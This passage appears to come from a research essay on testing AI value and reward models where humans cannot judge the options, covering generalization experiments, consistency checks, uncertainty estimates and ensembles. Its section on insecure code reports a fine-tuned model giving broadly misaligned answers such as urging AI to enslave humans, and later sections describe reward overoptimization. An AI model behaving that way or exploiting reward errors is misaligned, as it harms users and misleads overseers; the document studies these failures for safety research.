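Reward models trained only on easy tasks sometimes work well on harder ones. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes reward models trained this way to score each step of a solution. A language model trained with them reached 34.0% accuracy on harder tasks, compared with 31.4% for one trained to imitate worked solutions from the full dataset.

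Other recent results are less encouraging, especially when the test questions differ greatly from the training questions. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted the questions in six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty and trained models from several families on one level at a time. Training helped less the further the test level was from the training level, whether the test questions were harder or easier, and this held for models of every size. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) grouped nearly 45,000 problems by similarity of subject matter and trained models on one group. The models improved on the problems most similar to that group, but they improved less as similarity fell and got worse on the least similar problems.

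How well a model generalizes can depend on how new cases differ from its training cases, as well as on how much they differ. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), the benefits of most training methods carried over from short planning problems to longer ones. When the same procedure appeared in a different form, the benefit was close to zero or negative. A developer who tested only longer problems would have overestimated performance on problems in a new form.

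In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual test datasets are too easy for these methods because truth is the most prominent feature in them. They built harder datasets. In one, each statement had a label for factual correctness and an unrelated label for political leaning. Most methods sorted the statements by politics, even when the prompt asked about correctness. Another dataset mixed maths solutions with political opinions that a liberal or a conservative might hold. Ideally a method would be confident about the maths and unsure about the opinions, but none did this reliably.

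This second test is awkward for value models. Canavan and colleagues treat the political claims as questions without a definite answer, which is sensible if the aim is to find the truth. But a value model is meant to judge claims like these, so the easy cases with undisputed labels may be least like its real work.

### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

In all these experiments, researchers decided in advance which cases outside the training data to test. Training can also change behaviour in cases nobody thought to test. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with code that had undisclosed security flaws. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests.

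It also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It recommended that AI enslave humans when asked for philosophical thoughts about AI, and suggested a hitman when asked about a disappointing husband. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models showed hardly any effect. The researchers had first described this result, which they call emergent misalignment, in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

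In one of their control experiments, they trained a model on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code, for example to teach a class about security. The broad misbehaviour largely disappeared. Both models had learned to write the same code, so a test on programming tasks couldn't have told them apart. Their training examples differed in what they implied about the assistant's intentions.

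Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found it more brittle than earlier work implied, and suggests that it may partly reflect quirks of the datasets and evaluations. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate changes substantially with the judge or cut-off used to score the same answers. The 20% figure therefore depends partly on how the answers were scored. The comparison between the two versions of the training data is more reliable, because the same judge scored the answers in both cases.

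GPT-4o was writing answers rather than scoring options, but developers build reward models by fine-tuning the same sort of language model, and that training could have equally unexpected side effects. Some of these side effects may be predictable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training could be used to predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. Fitting such a predictor still requires some questions whose answers people can score.

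### The inference by analogy

Suppose a training method has passed a dozen of these tests. The argument for trusting it on options that nobody can judge runs as follows:

1. The method produced correct verdicts across gaps that people could check.
2. Those gaps resemble the real one in whatever makes generalisation succeed.
3. The model already holds the concept that it needs on the far side of the real gap.
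4. So the method will probably produce correct verdicts there too.

Clymer and colleagues compare their datasets to the wind tunnels and pressure chambers in which engineers test aircraft parts. A part that does well in these tests is more likely to do well in flight, though it isn't certain to. The comparison is a fair defence of running the experiments, since a method that fails on a small gap deserves little trust on a larger one.

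The argument fails at its second premise. Aerospace engineers know which physical quantities must match between a model test and a real flight. One is the Reynolds number, which is air density times speed times length, divided by viscosity. A one-tenth-scale model needs ten times the speed to match it in the same air. That could exceed the speed of sound, where air behaves differently, so engineers may compress or chill the air instead. They don't need the test to look like a real flight because they know which similarities matter.

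Nobody has a list like this for value models. The experiments suggest some candidates, including the difference in difficulty, the form of the problem, the quality of the supervision and whether another feature is more prominent than the right one. They don't show how to combine these into a single number, or whether there are others. Superficial difference is clearly a poor guide to generalization. LLaMA-30B generalized more easily between Python and US history, which look very different, than between ordinary instructions and instructions with a $100 bribe.

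Researchers can partly test the second premise by asking whether success on some gaps predicts success on others. The results so far are mixed. None of the methods that Clymer and colleagues compared consistently beat the rest across individual shifts, and the methods found by Claude agents carried over to some datasets and not others. Results were more predictable across model sizes. Over the 69 shifts, the accuracies of a 13-billion-parameter model and LLaMA-30B had a correlation of 0.95. But both models were tested on the same shifts, and the larger was little more than twice the size of the smaller.

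Some good evidence supports the third premise for familiar concepts. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that uses no human labels and searches for labels that fit together according to the language model itself. It did as well as training on correct labels for school maths and questions about common misconceptions, and it beat training on human preference labels on a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. These results would be hard to explain unless the model had already learned something close to those concepts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) suggests that models had already learned unwanted concepts too. Blocking one pattern of internal activity that existed before fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero.

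But pretraining data is full of writing about helpfulness and bad characters. The value of an option beyond human judgment may depend on something that no text describes. If a model has no concept of that thing, even a training method that is excellent at bringing out existing concepts won't help the model judge the option.

In all of these experiments, people can judge the withheld cases, and better design can't change that. A model that has learned to predict what people would say will therefore pass every experiment, as will a model that has learned which options are better. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that language models could do well on all their tasks by imitating human judgments. The two kinds of model give different answers only where human judgments are wrong or don't exist. Weak-to-strong experiments come closest to testing such cases, since copying the supervisor lowers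 the score, but the researchers can tell that the supervisor is wrong only because people know the right answer. The problem is smaller if "correct" just means what people would say on seeing the option, since the developer then wants a model that predicts people well.

Withheld value judgments can also leak into a model's training data. Researchers could withhold every judgment about IVF, train a value model on other medical questions and compare its judgments with the Australian surveys from 2001. But a language model's pretraining data would contain decades of argument about IVF, and reports that most people came to accept it. Pretraining a model only on older text would avoid this, but it would leave much less text to train on and probably produce a weaker model.

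### Withholding cases from the contentment example

In the contentment example, c = s in every judged option, so there are no verdicts to withhold on options where c and s differ. Suppose researchers collect verdicts on some options where they differ moderately. They then train the model only on options where c = s and test how it judges the withheld ones.

Suppose too that people's values match Model C. With the status quo still at 6, two withheld options are enough to catch Models A and B:

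| Value model | Option with c = 7, s = 4 | Option with c = 8, s = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A (contentment only) | 7, above the status quo | 8, above the status quo |
| B (self-direction only) | 4, below | 5, below |
| C (equal weights) | 5.5, below | 6.5, above |

Most people would reject the first option and accept the second. Model A gets the first wrong, and Model B gets the second wrong.

Options with c = s can't reveal the weights, so a method could pass by luck. To check for this, the researchers would repeat the experiment with other pairs of features that usually go together, such as a patient's comfort and health, or a politician's popularity and honesty. A method that repeatedly arrives at the weights people use deserves more trust than one that has done so once.

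Even then, passing the test determines the model's weights only approximately. A weighted average with weight w on contentment ranks both withheld options correctly whenever w is between 1/3 and 2/3. A model with w = 0.65 therefore passes, but it scores the option with full contentment and no self-direction at 6.5, above the status quo, while people with the values of Model C would score it at 5. Withholding options with larger differences between contentment and self-direction would narrow the range of passing weights, but only until the differences are so large that people can no longer judge the options.

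The withheld verdicts are also the developer's most useful training data, because only they contain information about w. Training on even a few may change the result. Clymer and colleagues found that replacing 6 of 650 training examples with far-side ones sharply improved accuracy on a test of whether models echo a user's mistakes. In another experiment, the better response was always the shorter one in the original training examples but the longer one in the test. The model kept choosing short responses even when 10% of its training examples came from the far side. A developer can't know in advance which case the contentment example resembles.

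One compromise is to withhold some options for a test and then train on them. The developer first trains on options where c and s differ by at most 2 points and tests on those where they differ by 3 to 5. If the method passes, the developer trains the final model on both sets. The final model has more information than the one that passed, but no withheld verdicts remain to test it on. The reason to trust it on the option with c = 10 and s = 0 is therefore that the same method worked across a smaller gap.

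## Consistency and invariance checks

Experiments that withhold human judgments from the model still need those judgments to score it. A consistency check doesn't, because it compares the model's verdicts with one another. If a value model scores a plan 8, then scores it 3 after someone changes only the name of the town, we know at least one score is wrong without having to judge the plan ourselves.

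### How a check works

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, gave this idea a general form. They look for a relation P between inputs and a relation Q between answers, such that whenever P holds for some inputs, Q must hold for the correct answers. Nobody needs to know what the correct answers are. A model f is consistent if, for all inputs,

P(x₁, x₂, …) implies Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

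A forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If the second forecast is below 50%, at least one of the two is wrong, but the check doesn't show which.

Here are three checks for value judgments:

| Check | P: relation between options | Q: relation between verdicts | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
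| Invariance | The options differ only in irrelevant details | The scores are equal | A plan scores 8 in one town and 3 in another |
| Monotonicity | The second option is at least as good in every respect | The second score is at least as high | A health plan scores lower after its authors add free dental care at no extra cost |
| Transitivity | The model compares a with b, b with c, and a with c | If a beats b and b beats c, then a beats c | A hospital beats a school, the school beats a park, and the park beats the hospital |

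Transitivity checks can find inconsistencies only in models that compare options directly. A reward model that gives each option a single score always passes, because ranking options by score is always transitive.

An invariance violation also gives a minimum size for the error. Suppose two options deserve the same score t and the model's scores differ by d. Then

|f(x₁) − t| + |f(x₂) − t| ≥ d

The plan with scores of 8 and 3 has d = 5, so the average error is at least 2.5 points, whatever score the plan deserves. But d sets no upper limit on the average error. If the model scores both versions 8 and they deserve 2, then d = 0 and both scores are off by 6.

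### Chess positions beyond human judgment

Chess programs play far better than any person, so people can see which program won a game but often can't tell whether a program evaluated a single position correctly. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that evaluates positions from −1 (a loss) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (a win).

The rules of chess imply that some positions should receive the same evaluation. Pawns move in only one direction, and castling depends on where the king and rook started, but in positions without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change who should win. The researchers generated 200,000 such positions, rotated and reflected each one, and recorded the largest difference between Leela's evaluations.

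They also ran three checks on 400,000 positions from a database of games. If a player has only one legal move, the evaluation should be the same before and after that move. It should also stay nearly the same after the move Leela ranks best. Finally, if White and Black swap positions, each should get the evaluation the other had before.

| Check | Differ by more than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
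|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting the board | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing Leela's recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing a forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Most of the differences were small, but in about 1,200 of the 200,000 positions (0.6%), at least one evaluation was off by more than 0.125. Some failures were much worse. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because the move let White force checkmate. Even a beginner who couldn't evaluate either position could see that the two estimates were inconsistent.

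Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. The researchers also looked for failures with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters positions and keeps those with the largest inconsistencies. It found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did, but fewer failures at the 0.05 threshold (8.9% compared with 15.0%).

This matters for value models because an AI system that looks for the highest-scoring option is also running a deliberate search. If a few options get scores that are much too high, the system may find them even when random tests almost never do.

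### Forecasts and bail decisions

Fluri and colleagues ran similar checks on two OpenAI language models, GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5-turbo. They asked each model for the probability that an event would happen and, separately, that it wouldn't. The two answers should add up to 100%, but the total was off by more than 20 points in 10.9% of cases for GPT-4 and 52.6% for GPT-3.5-turbo. On a harder check using Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of A given B to that of B given A, GPT-4 failed in 58.8% of cases and GPT-3.5-turbo in 68.6%. The two checks aren't directly comparable, because the Bayes measure takes the square root of the gap between two products that should be equal, so a gap of just over 4 points counts as a failure.

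Improving one kind of consistency didn't improve the others. When the researchers told GPT-4 to consider the opposite question as well, its failure rate on opposites fell to 2.9%, but its failure rate on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

The bail experiment is closer to a value judgment. GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then decided again after the researchers made the suspects' criminal records better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail to the original suspect but granted it to the same suspect with a worse record. If an extra crime never counts in a suspect's favour, we can tell the model made a mistake without knowing who deserved bail. The researchers think the failure rate was low because the records contained only a few facts, which makes it easy to apply a simple rule, but the rule could still be wrong in law.

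In a test on human rights cases, too, deliberate search found inconsistencies that random changes mostly missed. Rewording a random fact rarely changed the model's decision, but rewording the fact to which the model had given most weight reversed half of its findings of "no violation".

### Distractors and pressure

In some psychology experiments, pleasant smells and loud noise influenced how people treated others. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) looked for similar effects in language models. They put one of 60 short stories or pictures before a moral question. A story might describe a picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell, and the moral scenario then began with "Later".

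In clear-cut cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories lowered the probability that Llama 3.2 3B chose the moral action by more than 30 points on average. But pleasant and neutral stories also lowered it, so part of the effect probably came from having extra text before the question. Three of the four models, including Llama 3.2 3B, were very small, and many of the effects on GPT-4.1, the only large one, were not statistically significant. The study shows that this kind of failure is possible, but it is weak evidence about the strongest current models.

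A model's answers can also vary when the question stays the same, so researchers need to measure that variation first. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) did this with everyday dilemmas from Reddit. Repeating the same question produced inconsistent verdicts on 4% to 13% of dilemmas, so it is unremarkable that small changes to the text flipped 7.5% of verdicts. Retelling the same conflict from another point of view flipped 24.3%. If the point of view is irrelevant, at least one verdict in each flipped pair is wrong, so at least 12% of the verdicts in this comparison were wrong.

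Pressure is another possible distraction. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) told nine models that experts or most people favoured one of two answers, without giving a reason. They called the pressure helpful if it pointed to the answer a benchmark counted as correct, and misleading otherwise.

| | Wrong answers that helpful pressure corrected | Correct answers that misleading pressure overturned |
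|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 40.2% | 31.8% |
| Moral questions | 36.8% | 37.1% |

Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can partly distinguish good pressure from bad on factual questions but not on moral ones. This conclusion is weaker than the table suggests, because before any pressure the models matched the benchmark on 50.3% of the moral questions, which is what they would get by guessing. If a model can't identify the answer the benchmark favours, there is no reason to expect it to yield more readily to pressure towards that answer.

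A model that gives opposite answers before and after the pressure must be wrong once, whichever answer is correct. The flip rate varied widely between models. Strong misleading pressure overturned 13.1% of GPT-4o's correct moral answers and 68.2% of GPT-4o-mini's. Asking models to reason before answering made most of them easier to sway.

### Rewording tests for reward models

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) also applies these checks directly to reward models. It starts from RewardBench, a standard test on which leading reward models choose the better of two answers at least 95% of the time. It then makes 28 kinds of change that should not affect which answer is better, such as adding typos, paraphrasing the text or putting quotation marks around both answers.

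Accuracy fell for every type of reward model tested, sometimes to well below the 50% expected from guessing. One of the simplest changes was to swap the formats of correct and wrong maths answers. In the original test, the correct answer always appeared in a box and the wrong one always came after a heading. After the swap, accuracy could fall from over 95% to 73%, so some of the original score had probably come from recognising the box.

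They then trained a reward model to give similar scores to an answer y and its paraphrase y′. For a request x and a human score h, the training minimised

(f(x, y) − h)² + α(f(x, y) − f(x, y′))²

The first term penalises disagreement with the human score, and the second penalises inconsistency. A larger α puts more weight on consistency. On the harder chat questions, the results were:

| | Original questions | Changed questions | Drop |
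|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 70.6% | 54.1% | 16.6 points |
| Training for consistency | 66.4% | 57.7% | 8.7 points |

The new model was more accurate on the changed questions, including changes it had not seen in training, but less accurate on the originals. Reducing inconsistency isn't enough by itself, because a useless model that gave every answer the same score would have no inconsistency penalty.

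A good test therefore also checks that verdicts change when they should. For *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) wrote four answers to each task in different styles, then a request to suit each answer. For a question about armed robbery, one request asked for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation suitable for teenagers. Each request also had two paraphrases. A reward model should change its ranking when the request asks for something different and keep it when only the wording changes. The best of 24 models picked the right answer out of four only 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Among reward models that judge using a language model's generated text or word probabilities, the more accurate ones tended to be less consistent.

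*Poolwise* (2026) compares a response's score under its original request with its scores under three rewordings of that request and three related requests for something else. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests models that score robots from video. It keeps the video the same and changes only the instruction, so researchers can attribute differences between scores to the wording.

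### Does consistency predict accuracy?

Forecasting is useful for testing this, because researchers can check a forecast's consistency immediately and its accuracy after the event. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, ran ten checks on forecasters built from eight language models. They measured inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the presidency, the trader can bet against both and profit whoever wins.

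They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster that always predicts 50% scores 0.25. A positive correlation in the table means that more inconsistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions generated from news articles |
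|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Same forecast after rewording | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

With a second measure of inconsistency, the combined correlations were 0.85 and 0.66. These are fairly strong, even though the researchers left out forecasters less accurate than guessing, whose inclusion would have favoured their hypothesis. For comparison, the models' error rates on a general-knowledge exam correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38.

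But the study covered only a few forecasters, and Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models may just be better at both consistency and accuracy. The choice of check also matters, because a developer who used the check on opposites to choose forecasters for the news questions would have tended to pick less accurate ones. A forecaster that gives 50% for every question passes that check and the rewording check perfectly.

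If consistency caused accuracy, making a forecaster more consistent should also make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted forecasts until they satisfied a consistency check. This improved consistency on that check but didn't reliably improve accuracy.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, use an election example to show that correcting an inconsistency can improve both forecasts or make one of them worse. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The second probability can't be higher than the first, since anyone who wins by at least 5% has also won by at least 1%. The smallest correction sets both to 45%. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the correction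 makes it worse.

They tested several corrections on a forecaster that used GPT-5.1 and web searches. One method removed every violation they measured but made the Brier score 4% worse. Their own method trained a second language model to read the reasoning behind related forecasts and revise them together. This improved the Brier score by 9.3% and removed 82% to 90% of the inconsistency.

This is good evidence that inconsistencies can help a developer find and correct errors. However, the second model learned from the outcomes of real events which revisions were improvements. For a value model, the equivalent would be correct verdicts, which are missing for the options that matter here. Researchers could measure how consistency relates to accuracy on options people can judge. To apply the result elsewhere, they would have to assume that the relation stays the same, and the experiments with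 withheld judgments depend on much the same assumption.

### Consistently wrong models

Passing these checks can establish very little, as the contentment example shows. Models A, B and C all pass transitivity because they give each option a single score. They also pass monotonicity because none of their scores falls when contentment c rises and self-direction s stays the same. If c rises by one point, A's score rises by 1, C's rises by 0.5 and B's doesn't change. Changing the town's name has no effect because the models use only c and s.

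Yet the models score the option with full contentment and no self-direction at 10, 0 and 5. At least two of these scores must be wrong, and comparing each model only with itself would not reveal the conflict.

A developer could try a stricter check, in which more self-direction must always raise the score. Model A would fail because it ignores s. But a developer who uses this check has already assumed that self-direction is valuable for its own sake, and therefore that Model A is wrong. The check also wouldn't determine how much self-direction matters. A model that weights contentment at 0.95 and self-direction at 0.05 would pass, and it still scores the new option at 9.5.

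Real models can have stable tendencies, but stability alone doesn't justify them. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports a test in which models had to choose whether to deal first with a living subject or an object. Rewording 262 prompts produced no statistically reliable change in how often four models put the living subject first. This suggests that the tendency doesn't come from the wording of the prompts, but it doesn't show whether putting the living subject first was right in each case.

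### Deciding what is irrelevant

The rules of chess determine which changes make no difference, but for value judgments somebody has to decide. Shaw and colleagues left out stories about events such as a death in the family, because bereavement could plausibly excuse a person from their usual duties. That was sensible, but it was a moral judgment, and another researcher might have excluded different stories.

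The other experiments have the same difficulty. A change in point of view may alter what a reader can reasonably infer about the people involved, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe it as a cue to social context. An expert's endorsement may be evidence, so an unsure model might be right to change its answer. People can even dispute whether a paraphrase keeps the original meaning, as in the argument over whether "200 people will be saved" means exactly 200 or at least 200.

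Whether failing an invariance check counts as an error also depends on what "correct" means. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, most philosophers chose the risky option when the outcomes were described as deaths, but only a minority did when the same outcomes were described as people saved. A value model that correctly predicted both results would fail an invariance check. If the correct verdict is whatever people would say on reading a description, the model has made no mistake. The failure is an error only under a standard that excludes the effects of wording, such as what people would conclude on informed reflection.

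Transitivity has a similar problem. Suppose one person ranks three options a, b, c, another ranks them b, c, a, and a third ranks them c, a, b. Two of the three people prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. A value model that correctly reported the majority's preference for each pair would violate transitivity, even though every person's own ranking is consistent.

Almost everyone agrees that many differences, such as a typo or the order of two options, don't affect which option is better. People are less likely to agree when the options are unprecedented. Suppose two plans are identical except that one affects ordinary people and the other affects uploads, human minds running on computers. Someone who thinks that only the mind matters will say the plans deserve the same score, while someone who doubts that uploads can feel anything will disagree. Until they settle this,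 they can't agree on whether different scores are a violation.

These checks are harder to apply to options that people can't judge, because a person has to confirm that P holds. An amateur can see that two chessboards show the same position rotated, even if they can't tell who is likely to win. A person can also confirm that two inputs list the same plans in a different order, even if they can't understand the plans. But they can't confirm that one description of such a plan is a fair paraphrase of another. The checks that remain are mostly mechanical, and a model could pass them all with a poor understanding of the plans.

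### Refutation without verdicts

These objections apply much less to a failure than to a pass. If everyone accepts that a change is irrelevant and the model's score moves by more than its usual random variation, the model has made an error, which can be found without anyone judging the option. Testing therefore takes little human work. Fluri and colleagues checked Leela on 200,000 positions without asking anyone to evaluate them, whereas Jin and colleagues needed about 60 people to judge each of their 148 scenarios. A developer can also keep searching for failures after people have run out of scenarios they can judge.

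The checks can also catch some mistakes on important new options. In the contentment example, a developer could have the model score both the short description of the new option and the 200-page proposal that never mentions the loss of self-direction. Readers would have to confirm that the two describe the same arrangement, but they wouldn't have to agree on whether it is good. Suppose a reward model trained to value self-direction scores the description 0 and the proposal 6. At least one score is off by 3 points or more, however much self-direction is worth. The developer would still have to find out which, perhaps by checking whether the model had missed the loss of self-direction in the longer text.

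## Uncertainty estimates and disagreement between models

Models A, B and C in the contentment example all pass the consistency checks, but they score the new option 10, 0 and 5. A developer who had trained all three would notice the conflict without asking anyone to judge the option. Disagreement between models is one sign that a value model may be extrapolating. A developer can also look at a single model's confidence, or measure how far an option lies from the training data.

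### Confidence

A reward model's confidence that judges will prefer one option to another comes from the gap between the two scores. The model is calibrated if its predictions come true at the rate it assigns them. For example, a two-point lead implies a probability of about 88%, so judges should pick the higher-scoring option in about 88% of pairs with that lead.

*WildReward* (2026) reports good calibration for reward models trained on people's real interactions with chatbots. Its researchers converted the score gap d into a confidence level:

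confidence = 1 / [1 + exp(−(a × d + b))]

They chose a and b to fit half of a benchmark and tested the formula on the other half. On average, confidence differed from accuracy by less than 3 percentage points. But both halves came from the same benchmark, so this test has the same weakness as a random split. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier research in which calibration got worse when the inputs changed, even where accuracy partly held up.

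Model A shows how confidence can mislead. In the judged options, c = s and all three models make identical predictions, so a calibration test on those options can't distinguish between them. A predicts that 98% of judges will prefer the new option to the status quo, but if B is right, only 0.2% will. Each additional point of c also adds one point to A's score, so the option with the most extreme value of c has the largest lead and gets the most confident prediction, however strange that option is.

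A single probability also mixes two kinds of uncertainty. A prediction of 50% may mean that judges are evenly split (aleatoric uncertainty), which more data would only confirm. Or it may mean that the model has too little data to tell (epistemic uncertainty). Only epistemic uncertainty is a sign that the model is extrapolating. *RewardUQ* (2026) gives a common framework for reward models that separate the two by adding an upper and a lower bound to each score. A wide range between the bounds means that the data don't determine the score precisely. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) describes models of epistemic uncertainty as generally more reliable on unfamiliar inputs.

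Developers already use these estimates in training. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses them to choose which comparisons to collect next. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) describes a model that learns a range of possible scores for each answer and lowers the reward when the score is uncertain. The paper reports that this model was better than existing methods at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and that a chatbot could train against it for longer before its answers got worse, although they did eventually decline.

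### Distance from the training data

Another approach is to build a model whose uncertainty grows as options get further from its training examples. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* proposes this for reward models. A popular design for neural networks in general is the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP).

The first part limits how much each layer of the network can stretch the differences between its inputs. If W is the layer's table of weights, σ the most that W can stretch any input and k the chosen limit, training replaces W with

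W × min(1, k/σ)

According to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), the first part of the method approximately preserves distances, so an input far from the training data stays far from it inside the network. The second part replaces the final layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives wider uncertainty ranges for inputs further from its training examples.

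The design has worked in some tests. *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (2026) trained classifiers on medical images and tested them on images from other datasets. Ordinary classifiers remained overconfident, while the SNGP's confidence fell. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) used an SNGP to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and sent the most uncertain pairs to a stronger language model. This improved accuracy more than sending the same number of random pairs, so the uncertainty estimates helped find pairs that benefited from a second opinion.

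The result depends on how the developer measures distance. Suppose people have judged options spread evenly along c = s from 0 to 10, so the average judged option has c = 5 and s = 5. The new option is √(5² + 5²) = 7.1 points from that average, the same distance as the option with c = s = 10, which people have judged. Distance to the nearest judged option distinguishes the two, because it is 7.1 for the new option and 0 for the other. But a network that has learned Model A may ignore s, in which case no distance measured inside the network would distinguish them.

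Distance also can't show whether a new feature matters. A car in an unusual colour may be far from every car in the training data and still be easy to classify. A developer who uses distance to choose which options a human reviews will get many false alarms and may miss a small change that matters a great deal.

### Building an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of value models trained for the same task, whose verdicts a developer compares or averages. The usual procedure for reward models is as follows:

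1. Copy a pretrained language model several times and give each copy a new final layer that outputs a single score, starting from different random numbers.
2. Train every copy on the same human comparisons in a different order.
3. Put the scores on a common scale, because raw scores from two models aren't comparable.
4. Have every member score each new option, and measure how far the scores spread.

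Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, built ensembles of five this way. They compared three rules for combining the scores, which would have these results for an ensemble of Models A, B and C:

| Rule | Status quo | New option |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 6 | 5 |
| Lowest score | 6 | 0 |
| Average minus half the variance | 6 | −3.3 |

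All three rules rank the new option below the status quo, but the average's ranking depends on which models are in the ensemble. With two copies of A and one of B, the average would be 6.7, above the status quo, while the other two rules would still reject the option.

These cautious rules treat an uncertain option as a bad one. If Model A is right, they reject the best option. A developer could instead have the system abstain or ask a person whenever the spread passes a threshold. To set the threshold, the developer could measure the spread on judged options that the models haven't seen, and choose a level that only 1% of them exceed. A lower threshold catches more errors but gives the reviewers more work. If no human can judge an option, the system can only abstain or fall back on something more familiar. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* recommends a fallback of this kind during training,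 which keeps an AI system closer to its original behaviour when the reward model is uncertain.

Disagreement between models and distance from the training data can lead to opposite conclusions about which answers to trust. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) compared chatbots trained with different strengths of a setting that discourages departures from their original behaviour. With a stronger setting, the chatbots' answers were closer to the centre of the reward model's training data, but the ensemble's scores for them disagreed more. Ranking the chatbots by distance would have given exactly the reverse of ranking them by disagreement. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) found that making networks preserve distances better didn't make their disagreement a better guide to error.

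### Twenty-five reward models

When an AI system searches for high-scoring answers, the scores may keep rising while the answers get worse, which is called overoptimization. Coste and colleagues found that the two cautious rules practically eliminated this when they picked the best of up to 12,500 answers. However, they measured the true quality of answers with a larger reward model that had also supplied the training labels, so any error the small models learned from it would have counted as correct.

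In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on human judgments and reached a less hopeful conclusion. At each of three model sizes, they pretrained a language model from scratch five times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of text. For each of three tasks, they then fine-tuned each of the five models five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task at each size.

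On familiar data the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, average accuracy was 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts, 69.2% on helpful replies and 91.3% on whether a summary was faithful to its source, with standard deviations of 0.8 points or less. But on the first two tasks, two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 outputs was best, at every size. Random choices would differ 94% of the time, so the models did agree to some extent, and some of their different choices may have been about equally good. Still, it wasn't possible to tell from a model's accuracy on familiar data which outputs it would favour.

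Differences in pretraining mattered more than differences in fine-tuning. Eisenstein and colleagues used single reward models and ensembles to pick the best of many summaries, then compared the picks with ordinary summaries using a reward model larger than any of those doing the picking. For the largest models tested, the picks scored higher than ordinary summaries 85.3% of the time with a single model, 87.3% with an ensemble of five that shared the same pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble of five that had different pretraining.

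All members of an ensemble still shared some mistakes. When the researchers trained a chatbot to score highly with an ensemble for helpfulness, about half its answers ended up as lists. In the human data, about 8% of answers were lists, and people had preferred them no more often than they had rejected them. Summaries roughly doubled in length when the model was trained for quality, and became short and left out numbers when it was trained for accuracy. Each member rewarded these changes, so there was little disagreement to reveal the problem. The researchers think ensembles estimate uncertainty well for close calls but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

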